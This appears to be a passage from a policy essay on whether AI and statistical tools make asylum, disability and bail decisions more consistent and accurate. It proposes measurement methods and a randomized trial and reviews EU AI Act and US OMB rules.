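In Britain, Home Office caseworkers make the first decision on an asylum claim. The department tested two tools with them and published an evaluation in 2025. One tool summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview and saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. The other searches the department's guidance on conditions in different countries and saved 37 minutes. The department removed 9 percent of the interview summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or didn't refer back to the transcript.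 The evaluation mainly covered time and caseworkers' opinions of the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools make two caseworkers more likely to reach the same decision on the same claim.

The Social Security Administration has long used a statistical model to pick out new claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. A newer program called IMAGEN helps staff find relevant medical evidence in long files, and a program called Insight checks draft decisions for errors. By the end of 2025, none of these three agencies had announced a language model that recommends granting or refusing a claim.

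Finding a recorded fact consistently is easier than judging a claim consistently. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used language models to sort Canadian refugee decisions into categories, and people then checked the results. On one question, about the Federal Court's screening of cases, two models agreed in all 200 decisions. But these were finished rulings, in which a judge had already set out the facts and the result. An interview transcript is harder to summarise consistently, because the summariser has to choose what matters.

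What a summary includes or leaves out can affect the decision as much as a recommendation would. Suppose an applicant says in her interview that the police detained her twice, but the summary mentions only one detention. When she describes both at a later hearing, an official who has read only the summary may think she is making up the second. Officials can catch the omission by checking the transcript, but the summary saves time because they don't have to read all of it.

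Summaries can also add noise or remove it, depending on how the agency uses them. If each official asks the model for a fresh summary, two officials may read different accounts of the same interview. If the agency keeps one summary on file, everyone reads the same account, but if it leaves out a detail such as an applicant's second detention, the caseworker and the judge who hears the appeal may both miss it.

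## The properties that make a gain in consistency real

Suppose an agency gives two judges the same 100 disability claims, 40 of which are valid. Judge A grants 20, all of them valid. Judge B grants 60, including all 40 valid ones. They disagree about 40 claims. Each makes 20 errors, because A refuses 20 valid claims and B approves 20 invalid ones.

The agency can buy one of three tools, and both judges will follow whichever one it buys.

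| | Claims granted | Claims the judges disagree on | Errors by each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 by A, 60 by B | 40 | 20 |
| Accurate tool | The 40 valid claims | 0 | 0 |
| Strict tool | 5 valid claims | 0 | 35 |
| Scrambled tool | 40 claims, 20 of them valid | 0 | 40 |

Every tool reduces both the disagreement rate and the gap in grant rates to zero, but with the strict tool or the scrambled tool, each judge makes more errors than before. The scrambled tool would be especially hard to catch because it grants 40 claims, which is both the average of what A and B granted and the number of valid claims.

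Fischman gives two reasons why some people might value consistency even when decisions are wrong. People can plan around rulings they can predict, and it may be unjust to treat similar people differently whatever the right answer is. Planning matters a great deal to a company drafting a contract, but much less to a warehouse worker with a back injury, because he couldn't have planned the injury. Equal treatment counts for more here, but the strict tool achieves it by refusing 35 people who qualify, all of whom B would have approved.

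### Agreement and accuracy

A court should measure disagreement between judges on the same cases, because judges with equal grant rates can still disagree about which cases to grant. Fischman's ideal test puts an identical case before two judges who decide in complete isolation. A court can come close by giving both judges the same file and a recording of the hearing. It should pick the cases before anyone knows who the judge will be, so that a judge's reputation can't affect which cases enter the sample.

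When grants are rare, the court should also report what share of one judge's grants a second judge would refuse. In the example, B would refuse none of A's grants, but A would refuse two-thirds of B's.

Measuring disagreement would not expose the strict tool or the scrambled tool. The court has to check decisions against a standard that neither the judges nor the toolmaker set. Auerbach and Sobel describe two usual ways of assessing officials. A "gold standard" tests them on model cases with known answers, but those cases may not resemble real ones, and officials may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A "community standard" compares them with their colleagues, which misses any error the colleagues share. Asking outside experts to decide a random sample of real files largely avoids both problems.

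The experts will sometimes be wrong too. Suppose they give the wrong answer on 10 percent of files, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with the judges' mistakes. A judge whose true error rate is *e* will then appear to make errors at a rate of

0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*) = 0.1 + 0.8*e*.

If a tool cut a judge's true error rate from 20 to 10 percent, the measured rate would fall from 26 to 18 percent, so comparison with the experts would understate the improvement but still show it. It is a bigger danger if the experts share the judges' mistakes. For example, if both rely on the same outdated list of jobs, a tool that copies the judges will look accurate.

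The outcome the tool predicts also has to match the legal question. When a bail tool predicts missed court dates but the legal question is whether the defendant will flee, court staff could check the match by reading the notes on 50 missed dates. If 10 defendants had fled and the other 40 had overslept or gone to the wrong courtroom, the score would mostly be predicting something other than flight.

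### How judges and clerks use the tool

Judges need to follow the tool to a similar extent. If only A adopts the strict tool, A's grants fall from 20 to 5, and A and B disagree on 55 claims instead of 40.

Override rates are a poor measure of how much a judge relies on a tool, because a judge who would have made the same decisions anyway looks obedient. A better method is to hide the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. Let *d*₀ be the share of decisions that differ from the hidden recommendation and *d*₁ the share that differ from one the judge has seen. If seeing a recommendation never pushes the judge away from it, the share of departures it prevents is

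1 − *d*₁/*d*₀.

In the Dane County bail trial, the two shares were 30.1 and 24.5 percent, so the recommendation prevented about 19 percent of the departures. A court could calculate this percentage for each judge and compare the results, but it would need many cases. Even with almost 1,900 hearings in the trial, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 7 to 31 percent.

The tool's inputs should not depend on who enters them. A court can check this by having two clerks enter the same 200 files separately and counting how many defendants end up on different sides of a cut-off. If a judge supplies the input, such as how long a claimant can stand, two judges have to assess the same files separately.

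Judges should give reasons when they override the tool, and somebody should review those overrides. A judge can write a sensible explanation for almost any decision, so reviewers should give the case to ten colleagues without revealing what the judge decided. If eight would also have departed from the recommendation, the judge has probably noticed something that the tool lacks, and the toolmaker may be able to add it. If only one would have, the override probably reflects the judge rather than the case. Reviewers should also examine some cases in which the judge followed the tool, because judges who have to justify only their overrides will learn that agreeing with it saves work.

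### Errors that averages hide

Suppose 30 of the 40 valid claims come from fluent English speakers and 10 from people who need an interpreter. Without a tool, the judges wrongly refuse a fifth of each group, which is 6 fluent speakers and 2 people who need an interpreter. With the tool, they wrongly refuse 3 and 4. The total falls from 8 to 7, but a deserving claimant who needs an interpreter is now twice as likely to lose as before. Courts should therefore publish wrongful refusals and wrongful grants for each group, using the outside experts' answers. Grant rates by group are not enough, because they don't show how many people in each group deserved to win.

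Agencies should log every change to a tool and test its effect. They could run a fixed set of 1,000 old files through the old and new versions and publish how many results changed, in which direction and for which groups. If ICE had done this in 2017, the results would have shown at once that the change ended recommendations of release. For a language model, the agency should also run the old version twice. If 20 of the 1,000 answers differ between those two runs, 25 differences after an update are little evidence that the update had an effect.

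Finally, a person who loses should be able to reach a decision-maker who doesn't rely on the tool, since otherwise one error can follow the person through every stage. An agency can test whether reviewers rely on it by hiding the recommendation from them in half of the appeals. If reviewers overturn 20 percent of refusals without the recommendation and 8 percent with it, the tool is influencing appeals as well as first decisions. Outside experts would have to judge which reversals were right. The agency should also count how many people appeal. If only 10 of 100 wrongly refused claimants do, 90 errors will remain even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

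### Why bail comes closest

Any court can log changes, review overrides and check whether judges follow the tool to a similar extent, if its managers want to. How fully it can meet the other conditions depends on the kind of cases its judges decide.

| Condition | Bail | Disability | Asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several judges can decide the same case | Yes, from a recording of a short hearing | Yes, mostly from the file | Partly, because so much rests on testimony |
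| Outside check on accuracy | Court attendance, for released defendants | Expert panels only | Expert panels only |
| Target close to the legal question | Fairly close where the law is about appearing in court | No, usually past decisions | No, usually past decisions |
| Inputs the same whoever enters them | Mostly: age, charge, record | Partly: a judge decides what the claimant can do | Rarely: a judge decides whom to believe |
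| Errors by group | For released defendants, with adjustments for the rest | Only if a panel rereads files | Only with a panel, and many nationalities have few cases |
| A later decision without the tool | Yes, but perhaps after days in jail | Yes, if the agency keeps one stage free of it | Possible, but the same department runs the courts and the appeals board |

Bail decisions are easier to check because courts later record whether defendants appear, which is part of what judges are predicting. But attendance records don't settle how much risk justifies jailing someone.

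Disability claims may have become harder to standardise. GAO reports that the share of disability decisions made at the last two steps of the legal test, which need the most judgement, rose from 29 percent in 2000 to 49 percent in 2014. It also found that judges allowed claims by people with a lawyer or other representative at nearly three times the rate of claims by people without one. Representatives probably choose stronger claims, which would explain some of the gap, but they also collect the medical evidence. A tool that reads only the file would therefore treat a thin file as a weak claim.

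Asylum meets the fewest conditions, and recent decisions, about 94 percent of them refusals, would be poor training data for a tool.

### The missing trial

An experiment on disability claims could test most of these properties together. It would work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent claims and remove the decision and anything else that identifies the judge.
2. Send each file, with a recording of the hearing, to four randomly chosen judges. Two see the tool's output and two don't, and nobody knows what the others decided.
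3. For each file, record whether the two judges with the tool disagreed and whether the two without it did.
4. Send every file on which the four judges were not unanimous to a panel of three outside experts, who see neither the decisions nor the tool's output. Add a random sample of the unanimous files.
5. Months later, return some files to the same judges under the same conditions, to measure how often judges disagree with themselves.

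The experts should be able to answer that the law requires a grant, that it requires a refusal, or that either would be acceptable. This would separate errors from the cases Fischman calls indeterminate. Some files should also go to two separate panels, because a standard that varies by panel has the same problem as decisions that vary by judge.

Using the same files with and without the tool makes the trial smaller. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of size *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of files is roughly

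*n* = 7.84 × *V* / *d*²,

where *V* is the variance of the quantity that researchers compare. Suppose the tool lowers the disagreement rate from 25 to 20 percent, so *d* is 0.05. If different files went to each condition, *V* would be 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.3475, and the trial would need about 1,100 files in each.

Using the same files in both conditions helps because some files are harder than others. Suppose judges always agree on half of the files, and that on the other half two judges disagree 50 percent of the time without the tool and 40 percent with it. The pair without the tool and the pair with it will then both disagree on 10 percent of all files (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), compared with 5 percent if the two disagreements were unrelated. *V* falls by twice the 5-point difference, to 0.2475, and the trial needs about 780 files. At four decisions per file, that is about 3,100 decisions,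 instead of 4,400 if different files went to each condition.

Sixty judges could share the work, at about 52 files each. A judge who closes 500 cases a year handles about two per working day, so 52 files would take around five weeks. Using far fewer judges would be a mistake, even if they had time to read every file, because the results would mostly reflect those particular judges.

On the same assumptions, the four judges would differ on about 330 files and agree on about 450. The experts need to review only the 330 to work out whether the tool made decisions more accurate, because on the other files judges decided the same way with it as without it. But errors that all four judges share appear only in the unanimous files. If the panel rejected the judges' answer on 10 of a sample of 100 unanimous files, the judges would be making the same mistake on roughly 45 of the 450.

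The trial would cost about $12 million for 3,100 decisions and three expert readings of 430 files, at the roughly $2,800 per decision that the agency paid in its last national review. GAO found that the agency spent at least $11 million in fiscal year 2016 on five kinds of quality review, some of which may overlap, and had never systematically evaluated them. Officials credited quality reviews and training with a 5-point fall in the range between generous and strict judges from 2007 to 2015. A trial could also test claims like that, and could include a third group of judges who discuss cases with colleagues but have no tool.

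The trial would have weaknesses. Judges watching a recording can't ask their own questions, so the trial would miss disagreement caused by how they run hearings. They would also know that nobody's benefits depended on their answers. And a judge who saw the tool on some files might learn its patterns and apply them to the rest, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Keeping each judge in one group would prevent that, but the trial would need more judges so that a few unusual ones couldn't distort a group's results. The agency should promise beforehand to reopen any refusal that the panel finds wrong.

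Before seeing the results, the agency should commit to adopting the tool only if disagreement falls and errors do not rise, either overall or for any group large enough to measure. The strict tool and the scrambled tool would both fail this test.

A bail court could use the same design with recorded hearings and check some of the answers against whether defendants came to court. An asylum trial would have to include extra files with strong claims, because at the June 2026 grant rate a typical judge would approve only about 43 of 780 randomly chosen files, too few to show much about whom judges agree to protect.

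### What the law requires now

European and American rules both cover tools like these. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. It also lists tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending and tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output, and the system's design must help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. *Article 26* requires public authorities to use competent overseers, inform affected people and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Authorities that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative. Neither article requires an authority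 to measure whether its officials agree with each other, or to ask them for reasons when they override the tool.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the start date for systems on this list to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use by the new start date into compliance. *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of a system's role in a decision against them, and it was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether a refused asylum seeker can rely on it today.

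In the United States, the main federal rule is a memorandum that OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that this includes tools used in decisions about pretrial release, asylum risk assessments and critical federal benefits. Agencies must test such tools before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and give affected people timely human review. An independent reviewer must also check the impact assessment, but works for the same agency. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool.

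The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it covers the immigration courts and the Social Security Administration but not the state and county courts that hear most bail cases. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and limited pilots are exempt. OMB also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. That exclusion covers the disability grids and appears to cover the detention tool, whose point tables officials edited by hand.

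The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR Acting Director Issues PM 25-40* reports that the immigration courts are considering their own regulation on generative AI, and that the Board of Immigration Appeals could set guidelines in a published decision.

When a tool only advises a judge, much depends on whether its output counts as a principal basis for the decision. Kupor (2026), director of the federal personnel office, advises agencies on this question in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In his view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. It is one if officials in practice just ratify the output, even though a person signs the decision. His view concerns hiring and does not bind OMB, but a benefits agency could easily make the same argument about its judges.

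Hiding the tool's recommendation in some cases would provide evidence of whether judges decide independently. If judges depart from 30 percent of the recommendations they can't see but only 2 percent of those they can, they are mostly approving the tool's recommendations, whatever reasons they give in writing.
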